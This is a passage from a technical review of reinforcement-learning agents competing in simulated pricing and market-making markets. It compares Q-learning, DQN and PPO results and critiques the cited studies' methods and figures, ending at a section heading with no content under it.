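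A likely reason is that the fast seller can undercut for a long time before the slow seller's estimates reflect that a price no longer works. At a learning rate of 0.5, one update closes half the gap between an old estimate and the new evidence. At 0.01, closing half the gap takes 69 updates, and the seller updates each cell of its table only when it uses that cell.

Askenazi-Golan and colleagues showed theoretically that a firm that earns more than a rival that learns more slowly would not necessarily increase its profit by raising its own learning rate.

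The advantage can also go the other way. In *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025) let each of two firms choose its Q-learner's learning rate, exploration probability and discount factor from ten values each. They simulated all one million pairs of settings 40 times each. Prices were whole numbers from 0 to 6, production was free, and all buyers went to the cheaper seller, with total sales equal to 6 minus the lower price. The exploration probability stayed constant, and a firm's score was its average profit over all 40,000 rounds, including exploratory ones.

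Carissimo and colleagues then looked for the Pareto frontier, the pairs of settings where no change could raise one firm's profit without lowering the other's. In these pairs, the firm that earned more learned slowly, explored little and gave most weight to current profit, while the other learned fast, explored often and gave a lot of weight to future profit.

Exploration probably explains much of that. When a seller explores, it picks each of the seven prices with equal probability. A rival that charges 2 in such a round earns 5.14 on average, and the explorer earns 1.29. If both charged the competitive price of 1, each would earn 2.5. So an explorer's random high prices raise a steady rival's profit, whatever the two learning rates are. Since the firms on the frontier differ in three settings at once, we can't attribute the result to slow learning alone.

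Competing firms would have little reason to end up on this frontier, because at least one of them could gain by changing its settings. Carissimo and colleagues found only one pair of settings where neither firm would gain by changing its own. In that pair, both firms use a learning rate of 0.12, explore 27.8 percent of the time and have a discount factor of 0.22, which leaves profits slightly above the competitive level. If a firm knows its rival's learning rate and discount factor but not how much the rival explores, its best learning rate is usually about 0.8 rather than 0.12.

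### What each algorithm earns against itself

Results for two copies of the same algorithm provide a baseline for mixed pairs. With the logit demand of the standard design, Deng, Schiffer and Bichler found a profit index of about 0.6 for pairs of tabular Q-learners, 0.1 for pairs of DQN sellers and close to 0 for pairs of PPO sellers.

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) gives the PPO result some support. It finds that PPO sellers move toward the single-round Nash equilibrium, whether products are identical or different. But neural networks don't always lead to low prices. The soft actor-critic sellers in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* averaged an index of about 0.3.

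On these figures, two firms that both used PPO would earn much less than two that both used the older tabular method, so a firm that considered only how each algorithm performs against itself would choose the tabular method.

### A newcomer against a trained incumbent

The ranking seems to reverse when the algorithms compete in the same market. Deng, Schiffer and Bichler trained a tabular Q-learner for a million steps, froze its policy, and then had a DQN or PPO seller learn to compete against it. The new seller's profit index was mostly above 1, meaning it earned more than each firm would if both charged the monopoly price, while the tabular seller's index fell to about 0.

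| Sellers | First seller's profit index | Second seller's profit index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two tabular Q-learners, both learning | about 0.6 | about 0.6 |
| Two DQN sellers, both learning | about 0.1 | about 0.1 |
| Two PPO sellers, both learning | near 0 | near 0 |
| DQN or PPO newcomer, frozen tabular incumbent | mostly above 1 | about 0 |

The first three rows give the average for each pair. If the last row reflected how the algorithms compete in general, each firm would gain by replacing its tabular algorithm while its rival kept one, but both would earn much less once they had both switched.

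The last row may have a simpler explanation. The newcomers settled at a price of about 1.6, while the incumbent stayed at about 1.8. At those prices, the demand formula from the previous section gives a profit of 0.363 (an index of about 1.2) for the newcomer and 0.218 (an index of about 0) for the incumbent. If the newcomer had matched the incumbent's price, each seller would have earned 0.327. The most profitable single-round reply to a fixed price of 1.8 is about 1.61, almost exactly the newcomers' price. They had found the best response to a rival whose price did not change, which a tabular Q-learner could also do.

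The incumbent would need to learn very little to change this outcome. Against the newcomer's price of 1.6, it would earn most by cutting its own price to about 1.53. That single cut would raise the incumbent's profit by 28 percent, from 0.218 to 0.278, and remove nearly all of the newcomer's advantage by lowering its profit to 0.237, an index of 0.12.

A frozen policy may still change its price in response to what the rival charged last period, but it learned those responses by training against a particular partner. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) shows how poorly they can carry over to a new one. It trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners for two million steps, then froze them and paired them with sellers they hadn't trained with. The average index was 0.669 between original partners and 0.134 between new ones. All of the sellers were tabular Q-learners, so the 80 percent drop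 wasn't caused by one algorithm being better than another.

*Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022) likewise finds that high prices vanish when trained policies are tested outside the setting they learned in. It attributes this to overfitting, meaning that each policy has adapted too closely to one rival's habits, and finds that high prices are more robust when the algorithms have fewer possible strategies. Further learning can also restore high prices, but only after many iterations. When Calvano and colleagues let rematched sellers keep learning, the sellers needed tens of thousands of periods to coordinate again, which is more than a year at one price change an hour.

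The newcomer in Deng, Schiffer and Bichler's experiment had two advantages. It used a different algorithm, and it was the only seller still learning. Two further experiments would help to separate these effects. In one, a new tabular Q-learner would enter against the same frozen incumbent. If it also reached an index above 1, the use of DQN or PPO would explain little of the original result. In the other, the tabular incumbent would keep learning after the newcomer arrived. It would also be useful to freeze a DQN or PPO incumbent and introduce a tabular newcomer. The same ambiguity arises when researchers train trading agents one after another.

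Bichler and colleagues' setup is closer to the second experiment, because all their sellers learn throughout. When they combined different algorithms in one market, prices generally fell to near the Nash level, and no algorithm kept a large share of monopoly profit by keeping its rival's price high. These results make the frozen opponent a more likely explanation, but they don't prove it, because none of the combinations paired DQN or PPO with a tabular Q-learner with memory.

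Deng, Schiffer and Bichler also compared DQN with PPO. They trained the two algorithms in separate environments and exchanged the network weights every 1,000 steps. Between exchanges, each algorithm faced a fixed copy of its rival that was up to 1,000 steps out of date. Which algorithm earned more depended on the environment. For the case in which all buyers choose the cheaper seller and the results come from DQN's environment, the paper's main text and appendix give different winners.

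With this method, each environment has its own history of prices, and DQN can do well in one while PPO does well in the other. We therefore can't use the profits from a single market to decide which algorithm is better. A fairer comparison would have both algorithms learn in the same market from every transaction.

### When one firm has lower costs

Cost differences have a clearer effect, because a researcher can calculate what each firm would earn without learning. Martin, Normann and colleagues (*The Spoils of Algorithmic Collusion*, 2025) studied two Q-learners in Cournot competition, where the price is 91 minus total output. In the first of seven cases, both firms have a unit cost of 19. Each later case lowers one firm's cost by 3 and raises the other's by 3, until the costs are 1 and 37. Total output at the Nash equilibrium is 48 in every case, so any change in simulated output must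 come from how the algorithms respond to the cost gap.

Each firm remembers both firms' outputs from the previous period and chooses from 16 output levels between 0 and 45. Martin and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations per case. Total output was about 40, and the firms' combined profit was above the Nash level in all but the most unequal case. With equal costs, the firms together earned about 1,275, compared with 1,152 at the Nash equilibrium and 1,296 for a monopoly. That is a profit index of about 0.85, the same as for the price-setting Q-learners of Calvano and colleagues.

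Of the rules for how firms with unequal costs divide the extra profit, "equal relative gains", which economists devised for bargaining, fitted the simulations best overall. Each firm has a fallback profit, here the most it could earn if its rival produced the maximum of 45. Under this rule, each firm earns the same multiple of its fallback profit, and that multiple is as large as the market allows.

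In the middle case, the costs are 10 and 28. If its rival produces 45, the cheaper firm can earn at most 324, by producing 18, and the costlier firm can earn at most 81, by producing 9. The rule therefore predicts that the cheaper firm will earn four times as much as the costlier one. The highest profits in this ratio are about 1,144 and 286, each about 3.5 times the firm's fallback.

| Outcome when costs are 10 and 28 | Cheaper firm's profit | Costlier firm's profit | Total |
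| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fallback | 324 | 81 | 405 |
| Nash equilibrium | 1,089 | 225 | 1,314 |
| Equal relative gains | 1,144 | 286 | 1,430 |
| Highest joint profit | 1,640 | 0 | 1,640 |

The gains are equal only when measured from the fallback. Compared with the Nash equilibrium, predicted profits are 5 percent higher for the lower-cost firm and 27 percent higher for the higher-cost firm. If the fallback were the Nash profit instead, both firms would gain about 11 percent, and the lower-cost firm would get more of the total. Martin and colleagues tested both versions, and the first version predicted total profit more accurately in their main set of cases.

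The algorithms don't bargain with each other, and the data don't clearly favor this rule over one that gives each firm the same fraction of the largest gain it could get over its Nash profit. In the main cases, where total profit ranged from 1,275 to 1,800, the first rule's typical error in predicting that total was about 26 and the second's was about 29. In a further set of cases, where Martin and colleagues changed only the higher-cost firm's cost, the second rule did better, with an error of about 18 against 40 for the first. An equal split did far worse in the main cases, with an error of about 380, so two Q-learners with the same settings earn far from equal profits if their costs differ.

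Joint profit is highest when the costlier firm shuts down, but that firm has no reason to do so, because it would earn nothing and the simulation doesn't let the cheaper firm pay it to stay out. The cheaper firm's ordinary monopoly output of 40.5 wouldn't drive it out either, because that output leaves a price of 50.5, well above the costlier firm's unit cost of 28. The costlier firm could then earn about 127 by producing 11.25. The cheaper firm would have to produce 63, which pushes the price down to 28, to remove every opportunity for profit.

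The simulation caps output at 45, which rules out an output of 63, and the cap matters most when costs are furthest apart. With costs of 1 and 37, the lower-cost firm could keep its rival out by producing 54 if there were no cap, and would earn 1,944, compared with its Nash profit of 1,764. Under the cap, even if it could commit to an output in advance, it could earn at most about 1,823, and its rival would still produce a little. The survival of the least efficient firm is therefore partly a result of the set-up. A lower-cost firm with more capacity might learn to exclude its rival, although it would have to keep its output high afterwards, when cutting it would raise its immediate profit.

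In the most unequal case, Martin and colleagues put total profit at about 1,800, the same as the Nash total. Both firms therefore can't have earned significantly more than at the Nash equilibrium, as the paper says they did in every case. If the higher-cost firm gained, the lower-cost firm must have lost. That would give the lower-cost firm a reason to deviate, and in around 15 percent of simulations it was the only firm that could gain from a one-period change in output. In more than 60 percent, neither firm could.

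These results depended on memory. When the algorithms couldn't observe past outputs, both firms' profits stayed very close to the Nash equilibrium level, whatever the gap between their costs.

### Four kinds of seller in a supply chain

Larger markets allow more combinations of algorithms, but they also give researchers more ways to make mistakes. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing in Supply Chains*, Hazenberg, Ma and colleagues (2025) simulated four sellers that each offered the same five products. They estimated demand from a British giftware retailer's records for 2009 to 2011. Sellers changed prices weekly over two simulated years, and each run repeated those two years 30 times.

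Some sellers followed fixed rules, such as adding a set markup or slightly undercutting the average competitor. The others used one of three learning methods. MADQN is a set of independent DQN learners. MADDPG sellers choose their prices separately, but during training an evaluation network receives all their observations and actions. QMIX combines several value estimates into a joint one.

The table shows average revenue per seller over eight runs. The equality score is 1 if all four sellers earn the same revenue and 0.25 if one earns all the revenue. The last column shows how much market shares fluctuated, in percentage points.

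| Sellers in the market | Revenue per seller | Equality score | Fluctuation in shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 rule-based | £22,817 | 0.99 | 0.0 |
| 4 MADDPG | £89,861 | 0.88 | 9.5 |
| 4 QMIX | £393,121 | 0.70 | 17.5 |
| 4 MADQN | £997,669 | 0.58 | 22.4 |
| 2 MADDPG, 2 MADQN | £709,224 | 0.53 | 16.9 |
| 2 MADDPG, 2 QMIX | £213,682 | 0.64 | 16.4 |
| 1 MADDPG, 3 rule-based | £75,734 | 0.99 | 1.1 |
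| 1 MADQN, 3 rule-based | £945,045 | 1.00 | 0.7 |

The four MADQN sellers had the highest average revenue and, among the markets with a single kind of seller, the most unequal split of it. Their score of 0.58 is equivalent to one seller taking about 62 percent of revenue and the others 13 percent each. These sellers started with identical products, prices and costs, so this is another case of identical learners getting very different results, at least in revenue. Rule-based sellers divided the market almost evenly.

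Mixing algorithms had no consistent effect on revenue. Two MADDPG and two MADQN sellers averaged 30 percent more than the midpoint between the two unmixed markets, but two MADDPG and two QMIX sellers averaged 12 percent less. Hazenberg and colleagues report that MADDPG sellers rarely dominated a mixed market and that QMIX did worse when its rivals used other methods. The averages in the table combine both kinds of seller, so they don't show how much each kind earned.

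If all four sellers in the last row had nearly the same revenue, each rule-based seller earned about 40 times as much with one MADQN rival as it did among other rule-based sellers. That is hard to believe for a seller with a fixed markup, and the two figures may not measure the same thing. The market with one MADDPG seller has a similar problem. The text gives its total revenue as £628,016, but the average per seller implies a total of about £303,000.

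High revenue in this market is also weak evidence of good pricing. Demand hardly responded to price. A 10 percent increase reduced sales by only about 0.7 percent, so it raised revenue by about 9 percent. Hazenberg and colleagues acknowledge that MADQN and QMIX exploited this by raising prices. Real customers would eventually stop buying as prices rose, and sellers in the logit market would lose customers much sooner.

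The exploration settings are a more serious concern. MADQN and QMIX began by choosing every action at random, and the probability of a random choice then fell by 0.5 percent after each two-year episode. After 30 episodes it would still be about 86 percent. If the program followed this description, the most successful sellers were changing their prices mostly at random. Because demand was so insensitive to price, random increases would bring in a lot of money, while a rule that kept prices above cost would limit the damage from decreases. Random changes could also leave identical sellers with very unequal revenues.

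Hazenberg and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the learning and rule-based markets. But their test compared only four pairs of sellers, so it could not have produced a p-value below 0.125, no matter how much more the learning sellers earned. Using the eight independent runs as the observations would have given the test a real chance of detecting a difference.

### Which advantages recur

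Lower cost is the most reliable advantage in these studies, and it doesn't depend on learning. In one market that Bichler and colleagues simulated, demand is linear and the two producers have unit costs of 0 and 0.2. At the Nash prices of 0.45 and 0.50, the lower-cost producer earns 0.169 per period and the other earns 0.090. Most of the algorithms in the study settle near those prices, so the lower-cost producer should earn nearly twice as much as the other whichever of these algorithms it uses.

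When learning keeps prices high, the firm with higher costs tends to gain more relative to its Nash profit. Equal relative gains predicts this in Martin and colleagues' middle case, and they note the same pattern in Calvano and colleagues' simulations of price competition with unequal costs. Martin and colleagues also cite an experiment by Fischer and Normann in which people played a Cournot game with unequal costs. The players kept output low only if they could communicate, and the less efficient firm again did relatively well.

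The ability to keep adapting is probably another advantage, given how badly frozen policies do against unfamiliar rivals. But this advantage may be temporary, because an incumbent that resumes learning can cut its price. How long the newcomer stays ahead then depends on how quickly the incumbent learns.

Neither a high learning rate nor a particular algorithm gives as reliable an advantage. The faster Q-learner earned more in one study but less in another, where it also explored more. Independent DQN sellers earned close to the Nash profit when buyers responded to prices, and had the highest revenue of any group when buyers barely responded. A firm choosing between algorithms would learn more from testing them with its own costs and customers, against rivals that are still learning, than from these rankings.

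## Trading simulations: market makers that compete for the same orders

In most of the pricing simulations, the higher-priced seller kept some customers because buyers saw the products as different. But a share in a company is the same whoever sells it, so a market maker may trade nothing if it asks slightly too much, or trade a lot at a loss if it asks slightly too little.

### A benchmark with equal profits

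In *Equilibria and Learning in Competitive Market Making*, Onger and Foscari (2026) calculate the outcome of this competition when market makers carry no inventory from one round to the next. Each market maker posts a bid, the price at which it will buy, and an ask, the price at which it will sell. A trader who knows the asset's value buys at the lowest ask if that value is above the midpoint between the highest bid and the lowest ask, and otherwise sells at the highest bid. Market makers that tie for the best quote share the order equally.

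Suppose the value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and two market makers both bid 0.20 and ask 0.80. The trader buys when the value is above 0.50 and sells when it is below. The value averages 0.75 when the trader buys, so a market maker earns an average of 0.05 on each sale. Purchases earn the same, and because the two split the orders, each makes an average of 0.025 per order. If one of them switches to 0.21 and 0.79, it gets every order and earns an average of 0.04. The undercutting stops at 0.25 and 0.75, where neither earns anything on average.

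Onger and Foscari prove that this game always has an equilibrium without randomisation, and that every market maker's expected profit in such an equilibrium is zero. They also prove that if two market makers learn with no internal regret, a close relative of no swap regret, and the distribution of values meets an extra condition, their average prices approach the range of equilibrium prices as the price steps get finer. By this benchmark, identical market makers should end up with equal profits. The benchmark doesn't cover deep Q-networks, which have no such regret guarantee, or market makers that hold inventory.

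### Three identical learners on a simulated exchange

The three identical traders that averaged $129,000, −$5,000 and −$45,000 also competed for orders, which went to whichever trader quoted the best price. Fernández Vicente, Fernández Rebollo and García Polo first reported the experiment in *Deep Q-Learning Market Makers in a Multi-Agent Simulated Stock Market* (2021), and it later became a chapter of Fernández Vicente's thesis.

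A program called ABIDES simulates two-hour trading sessions on the stock exchange. In each session, 100 traders buy or sell at random, 10 trade on a forecast of the share's value, 10 follow trends, and a rule-based market maker supplies quotes. Together they determine the share price and a reference spread. The market makers under study compete for the orders of 50 other investors, who also buy or sell at random, always take the narrowest quote, and choose at random between equal ones.

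At each step, a learner picks one of 605 combinations of quotes and rates of unloading inventory. Both quotes range from zero to twice the reference spread. The reward is the spread earned on the learner's trades, plus any gain or minus any loss in the value of its inventory, minus the cost of unloading shares, which is one reference spread per share. Two market makers that don't learn also compete. One picks random quotes at every step, and the other picks random quotes when a session begins and keeps them until it ends.

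The learners start by acting almost entirely at random. In the 2021 version, the probability of a random action is multiplied by 0.99999 at each step, so it takes about 460,000 steps to fall from 99 percent to its floor of 1 percent. Each learner keeps its network across 250 sessions, and the experiment is repeated with five seeds.

The results below are in thousands of dollars. The original tables use a point to mark thousands, so their "1.018" means $1,018,000.

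| Experiment | Market maker | Average profit | Best result | Worst result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One learner | Learner | 159 | 782 | −148 |
| One learner | Random quotes | −23 | 13 | −94 |
| One learner | Fixed quotes | −37 | 0 | −91 |
| Three learners | Learner 1 | 129 | 1,018 | −94 |
| Three learners | Learner 2 | −45 | 111 | −393 |
| Three learners | Learner 3 | −5 | 434 | −343 |
| Three learners | Random quotes | −38 | 9 | −87 |
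| Three learners | Fixed quotes | −45 | 2 | −85 |

The lone learner ended up quoting about 0.8 times the reference spread on both sides, which is close to the best it could do. If both rivals choose at random from the same 11 quotes, a quote of 0.8 wins about 35 percent of orders and earns 0.280 reference spreads per order, ignoring inventory. A quote of 0.6 wins 47 percent and earns 0.279, while 1.0 earns 0.251.

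With three learners, the quotes diverged. Learners 1 and 3 both averaged about 0.6 on each side, though learner 3's buying quotes were more erratic. Learner 2's selling quotes drifted above the reference spread. All three unloaded about 20 percent of their inventory at each step.

Learner 2's quotes suggest that it lost money by buying shares and then asking too much to resell them. A market maker that gains 0.6 reference spreads when it buys a share and another 0.6 when it sells the share to another investor earns 1.2 in total. If it asks too much to find a buyer, it has to unload the share at a cost of 1.0, and so loses 0.4 overall. Learner 2 did no better than the rival that drew its quotes at random once a session. An unlucky start or too little exploration could have kept it from learning better quotes.

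Learners 1 and 3 probably hadn't found their best responses either. With learner 2 left out, if one of them always quoted 0.6, the other would earn about 0.15 reference spreads per order by also quoting 0.6 and about 0.24 by undercutting to 0.4. This is only a rough test, because the reported quotes are averages and the actual quotes may have varied a lot.

The two publications give the same results but differ on one detail of training. In the 2021 version, the agent empties its memory after each retraining, so it trains on only the latest 200 steps, which can cover at most a third of its 605 actions. In the thesis version, the agent keeps older experience.

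### What the agents' numbers can show

The three learners have the same network, reward and choice of actions, so the numbering of the learners is arbitrary, and their average profits must converge with enough seeds. Suppose that in every run one learner earned 129, another −5 and the third −45, but chance decided which learner earned which amount. Over many seeds, each would average about 26.

With only five seeds, learner 1 could have averaged 129 by earning 129 in every seed, or by earning 283 in three seeds and losing 102 in the other two, with each of the other learners winning once. In the second case, the three averages would be 129, −25 and −25, close to the reported ones, but the gaps within each run would be more than twice as large. Telling the two cases apart requires the results for each seed.

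The tables' other columns suggest that the set-up may have favoured learner 1, but it is unclear which sessions they cover. The reported standard deviation for learner 3 is 24, but any 250 results that include both 434 and −343 must have a standard deviation of at least 35, so the columns either cover all 1,250 sessions from the five seeds or combine different calculations. If they cover all 1,250, learner 2 never earned more than 111 in a session, and learner 3's results varied too little for it to have averaged 129 in any seed. Learner 1 would then probably have finished first in all five seeds. If the three agents were equal, one of them would do that by chance only about once in 81 experiments, so the set-up probably gave learner 1 some advantage. Ties can't have been the reason, because investors choose at random between equal quotes.

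The averages also cover all of training, including the early sessions of mostly random quotes. Fernández Vicente attributes the lone learner's jump in profit around session 175 to less exploration. With three learners, learner 1's returns also stood out from about session 175, while learner 3 became profitable only near the end, which somewhat reduced learner 1's profit. The ranking might have changed again if training had continued. To compare the final policies fairly, a researcher would turn off learning and exploration and then run new sessions.

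### Trained agents against a beginner

Fernández Vicente next tested whether two trained agents would succeed in a new market. One was the best of the ten networks saved in the single-learner experiment, which came from session 200. The other was the winner of the three-learner experiment, also taken from session 200. Both had stopped learning, and they competed for 250 sessions against a new learner and the two market makers that don't learn. The results are again in thousands of dollars.

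| Market maker | Average profit | Best result | Worst result | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen, trained as the only learner | 780 | 10,447 | −8,187 | 1,442 |
| Frozen, trained with two other learners | 165 | 5,268 | −3,622 | 742 |
| New learner | 121 | 877 | −76 | 138 |
| Random quotes | −37 | 15 | −64 | 5 |
| Fixed quotes | −50 | −15 | −90 | 5 |

Fernández Vicente concludes that agents that keep learning are less risky than fixed ones, however good the fixed ones are. The new learner's profits did vary much less. But the better fixed agent earned more than six times as much on average, though the new learner's average includes its early mistakes.

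Both frozen agents did well until about sessions 175 to 200. The new learner then improved, the agent trained among rivals earned less, and the other frozen agent's results became more erratic. In the pricing experiment by Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, a new learner ended up far ahead of its frozen rival. In this simulation, the frozen agents had a long head start, and the test ended soon after the new learner became competitive.

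The average of 780 is also weak evidence of skill at quoting. This agent made $10.4 million at its best and lost $8.2 million at its worst, whereas the lone learner in the first experiment never made more than $782,000. Such large swings probably came from changes in the value of the shares it held, since these agents had no separate limit on how many they could hold.

### Why the market isn't zero-sum

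The market makers' averages add up to 99 in the first experiment, −4 in the second and 979 in the third. These totals don't fit Fernández Vicente's description of the market as zero-sum, from which the paper infers that when one agent does better, the others typically do worse. The description may look right because the second total is close to zero.

These market makers earn the spread from investors, pay to unload shares, and gain or lose money as the exchange price changes the value of their inventory. In Onger and Foscari's model, the game is zero-sum only if it includes the trader. Among the market makers alone, it is general-sum, meaning that their total profit depends on what they do.

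The three learners together made $79,000, half of what the lone learner had made, and tighter quotes are one likely reason. When a market maker cuts its quote from 0.8 to 0.6 reference spreads, investors save a quarter of what they would have paid it. Learner 1's $129,000 wasn't simply money taken from learners 2 and 3, and the guarantee for no-regret learners in games with a fixed total doesn't apply here either.

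### A newcomer that undercuts a frozen rival

The cause of unequal profits is easier to find in another trading simulation, where the agents differ. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making* (Wang, Ventre and Polukarov, 2025) trained several market makers with PPO. Each market maker observes the price, the time and its own cash and inventory, but not its rivals' quotes.

Agent A trained first, on its own, while another program varied the number of orders and the volatility of the price to make trading harder. Three new agents then trained against A, one at a time, with A no longer learning. B1's reward is its own profit minus a penalty for holding inventory. B2's reward is the negative of A's. B\*'s reward is a weighted mixture of the two. B\* chooses the weights itself, with a penalty for moving far from equal weights, and it put about 70 percent of the weight on its own profit.

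When each traded alone in a market with fixed conditions, A earned 506 and B1 earned 437. When they traded together, B1 earned more than A, 275 to 193. The table shows this pairing and the others. Distance is the average gap between a market maker's quotes and the mid-price.

| Pair | Profits | Shares of orders | Distances |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B1 | 193, 275 | 37%, 63% | 2.49, 2.13 |
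| A and B2 | 81, 261 | 16%, 84% | 2.52, 1.48 |
| A and B\* | 172, 285 | 33%, 67% | 2.53, 2.10 |
| B1 and B1 | 219, 223 | 50%, 50% | 2.12, 2.12 |
| B1 and B2 | 105, 234 | 24%, 76% | 2.17, 1.48 |
| B1 and B\* | 215, 219 | 47%, 53% | 2.15, 2.13 |

The two copies of B1 earned nearly the same, so the simulator doesn't seem to favour either position. A's weakness against B1 comes from how A was trained. In this market, a lone market maker gets almost every order whatever it quotes, so A had no reason to learn to quote tightly. B1 learned with A already in the market, and A could not respond.

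Switching from B1's reward to B2's gave the newcomer a much larger share of the orders, but lowered its profit by 14 and A's by a further 111. The drop of 14 is smaller than the standard deviation of either newcomer's profit, which is about 20. An agent can therefore greatly reduce a rival's profit while losing little of its own.

### How a small price cut becomes a large lead

Unlike Fernández Vicente's investors, the traders in this simulation don't always choose the best quote. The share of orders that a market maker receives is

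e^(−1.5 × own distance) / [ e^(−1.5 × own distance) + e^(−1.5 × rival's distance) ]

Here 1.5 is the decay rate implied by the reported shares. A higher rate would send more of the orders to the tighter quote. Suppose one market maker quotes 2.1 from the mid-price and its rival quotes 2.5. The first gets about 65 percent of the orders and earns 2.1 × 0.65 ≈ 1.36 per order in the market, ignoring inventory costs. The rival earns 2.5 × 0.35 ≈ 0.89. Quoting 16 percent closer to the mid-price gives the first market maker about 1.5 times its rival's profit.

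The same calculation gives the following results for other pairs of quotes.

| First distance | Second distance | First one's share | First one's profit per order | Second one's profit per order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 50% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2.1 | 2.5 | 65% | 1.36 | 0.89 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 82% | 1.23 | 0.46 |
| 2.1 | 1.77 | 38% | 0.80 | 1.10 |
| 1.33 | 1.33 | 50% | 0.67 | 0.67 |

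Cutting from 2.5 to 2.1 raises the first market maker's profit by 8 percent and lowers its rival's by 29 percent, so most of the first market maker's lead comes from the drop in its rival's profit.

This formula explains most of the simulation's results. Multiplying each agent's distance by its share and then by 205 reproduces every profit in the table of pairings to within 5 percent. B1's quote of about 2.1 is close to the best response to a rival fixed at 2.5, which is about 2.03 and would earn less than half a percent more. B1 could therefore have found its price by treating A as a fixed rival, without learning anything more subtle about it.

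A could have responded just as simply. Against a rival at 2.1, its best distance is about 1.77, and moving there would reverse the ranking by raising its profit from 0.89 to 1.10 and lowering B1's to 0.80. If both kept responding to each other, they would reach equilibrium at 1.33, with equal profits. The lead that Wang and colleagues measured therefore shows the advantage of being the only one to adapt, much like the newcomers' lead over frozen price-setters.

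Wang and colleagues attribute B2's lead over B1 to B2's inherently competitive policy. But B1 had trained against A, whose quotes were much wider, and didn't adapt to B2. According to the formula, B1 could have raised its profit about 30 percent by cutting its distance from 2.17 to 1.41. It would then have earned slightly more than B2.

They also find no evidence of collusion between A and B1, but they could hardly have found any, since A never responds to what B1 does. Prices can also be uncompetitive without coordination. Two copies of B1 both quote about 2.12, far above the equilibrium distance of 1.33, probably because B1 learned its quotes against an expensive rival.

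The profits themselves may be higher than they would be on a real exchange, because the price in this market moves at random however people trade. Real orders often come from traders with better information, so a market maker tends to buy just before the price falls and sell just before it rises. In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books*, Lejmi (2026) argues that simulators with random prices and formulas for filling orders tend to understate this problem and may overstate performance. Lejmi instead trained market makers on recorded orders from Polymarket, an exchange for bets on future events. None of the designs had a positive average result on markets the agents hadn't trained on. Lejmi ran each design with only one random seed, so the experiment can't show how much luck affected the differences between them.

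### Market makers that all keep learning

A better test of whether identical market makers drift apart would let them all learn at once and use more seeds. Oberle, Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026) come close to this in *Spreads Don't Price a Rival Market Maker's Information*. They train three PPO market makers together for ten million steps, with ten seeds for each setting. Orders follow the same kind of sharing rule, also with a decay rate of 1.5, and some go to a background quote at a fixed distance of 0.67.

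The price in this market responds to orders. It tends to rise when buyers outnumber sellers and fall when the reverse is true. One of the three market makers receives a private signal about which state the market is in. The signal is right between 55 and 100 percent of the time. At 55 percent it is almost useless, so the three market makers are nearly identical.

| How often the signal is right | Informed one's payoff | Average payoff of the other two | Informed one's spread | Average spread of the other two |
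| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 55% | 46.9 | 45.3 | 2.56 | 2.62 |
| 70% | 51.6 | 45.5 | 2.54 | 2.62 |
| 85% | 66.0 | 45.9 | 2.45 | 2.61 |
| 100% | 94.5 | 39.3 | 2.29 | 2.59 |

With the weakest signal, the payoffs differ by only 1.6 on average. The standard error of the difference is 1.7 over ten seeds, which implies that the difference typically varied by about 5 from one seed to another, or about 12 percent of what each agent earned. The small average is therefore unlikely to be the result of large gaps cancelling out across seeds, as it could be for Fernández Vicente's learners. Nearly identical market makers can learn together without one of them taking most of the profit.

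The contrast with Fernández Vicente's experiment may come from differences in the learning algorithms, inventory rules and amount of training. The rule for sharing orders may also matter. When Oberle and colleagues retrained their agents in a market where each order went first to the tightest quote, the lead of a perfectly informed market maker rose from 55 to 95. This shows that such a rule can magnify an existing advantage, but not that it would create a lead among identical agents.

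These results are further evidence that market making isn't zero-sum. Going from the weakest signal to a perfect one raised the informed market maker's payoff by about 48 and lowered each rival's by only 6. The informed market maker gained mostly by avoiding trades just before the price moved against it, and many of those trades went to the background quote instead. The rivals' spreads hardly changed, so an observer watching only their quotes would have missed most of the change in how profits were divided.

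Oberle and colleagues then checked whether the trained policies were best responses. They froze the other market makers and trained one uninformed agent for another million steps. Starting from its own policy, the agent made no measurable gain. They then replaced it with an agent that had learned without seeing rivals' quotes, and trained the replacement against the same frozen rivals. The replacement earned 12 to 25 more per episode than the original, and about 85 percent of the improvement came from holding less inventory.

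The original policies had therefore settled without reaching a Nash equilibrium. Joint training never found the better strategy, and that strategy's advantage seems to depend on rivals that don't adapt. Some runs also ended with worse policies than others. In two other versions of the game, one in three audited runs with a weak signal ended with a market maker that could earn 20 to 34 percent more after retraining against the same frozen rivals.

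## Experiments on why training fails and what steadies it

Joint training left Oberle and colleagues' market makers with policies that a replacement could beat. A learner can get stuck like this because what it has learned about its rivals is out of date or distorted by noise, because it stops experimenting too soon, or because its own choices affect its profit too little for it to learn from them.

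### Experience that has gone out of date

A DQN agent's store of past experience, called a replay buffer, can mislead it for a long time after rivals change their behavior. In the entry game, a sole entrant earns 2 and two entrants lose 1 each. Suppose a firm enters every period while its rival enters 20 percent of the time, so the firm earns 1.4 on average. Then the rival starts entering every period. If the firm's buffer holds the last 10,000 periods, the average profit from entering over those periods stays positive until 58 percent of them come from after the change. If the firm relies on this average, it keeps entering for more than 5,800 periods and loses 1 in each.

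A smaller buffer would adapt sooner but hold fewer examples of each action. Buffers with the same number of steps can also hold data of very different ages. In *PowerMarketJax*, Pan, Qin and colleagues (2026) simulated five electricity markets and gave some of their learners a buffer of 32,768 market steps. This buffer covers about 11 of the 200 training rounds in one market, but 128 of 400 in another, where each round produces only 256 steps.

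Tayeen, Biswal and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of Independent Learning in Network Agents*, tested the effect of a buffer in a computer network rather than a market. Each of their DQN agents controls a router and chooses which of two links to send requests through. An agent earns a higher reward when replies come back quickly and few requests need resending. Without a buffer, one router's rewards swung widely between training episodes. The buffer steadied them, but they didn't rise during training, and the router reacted more slowly to changes in the network.

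A simple rule that always uses the link with the shortest delay delivered 10 to 36 percent more data than the agents did. Tayeen and colleagues report a learning rate of 1.0, which is extremely high for a neural network and could have made training unstable by itself, so stale experience may not be the main reason for the agents' poor performance.

### Noise from rivals that explore

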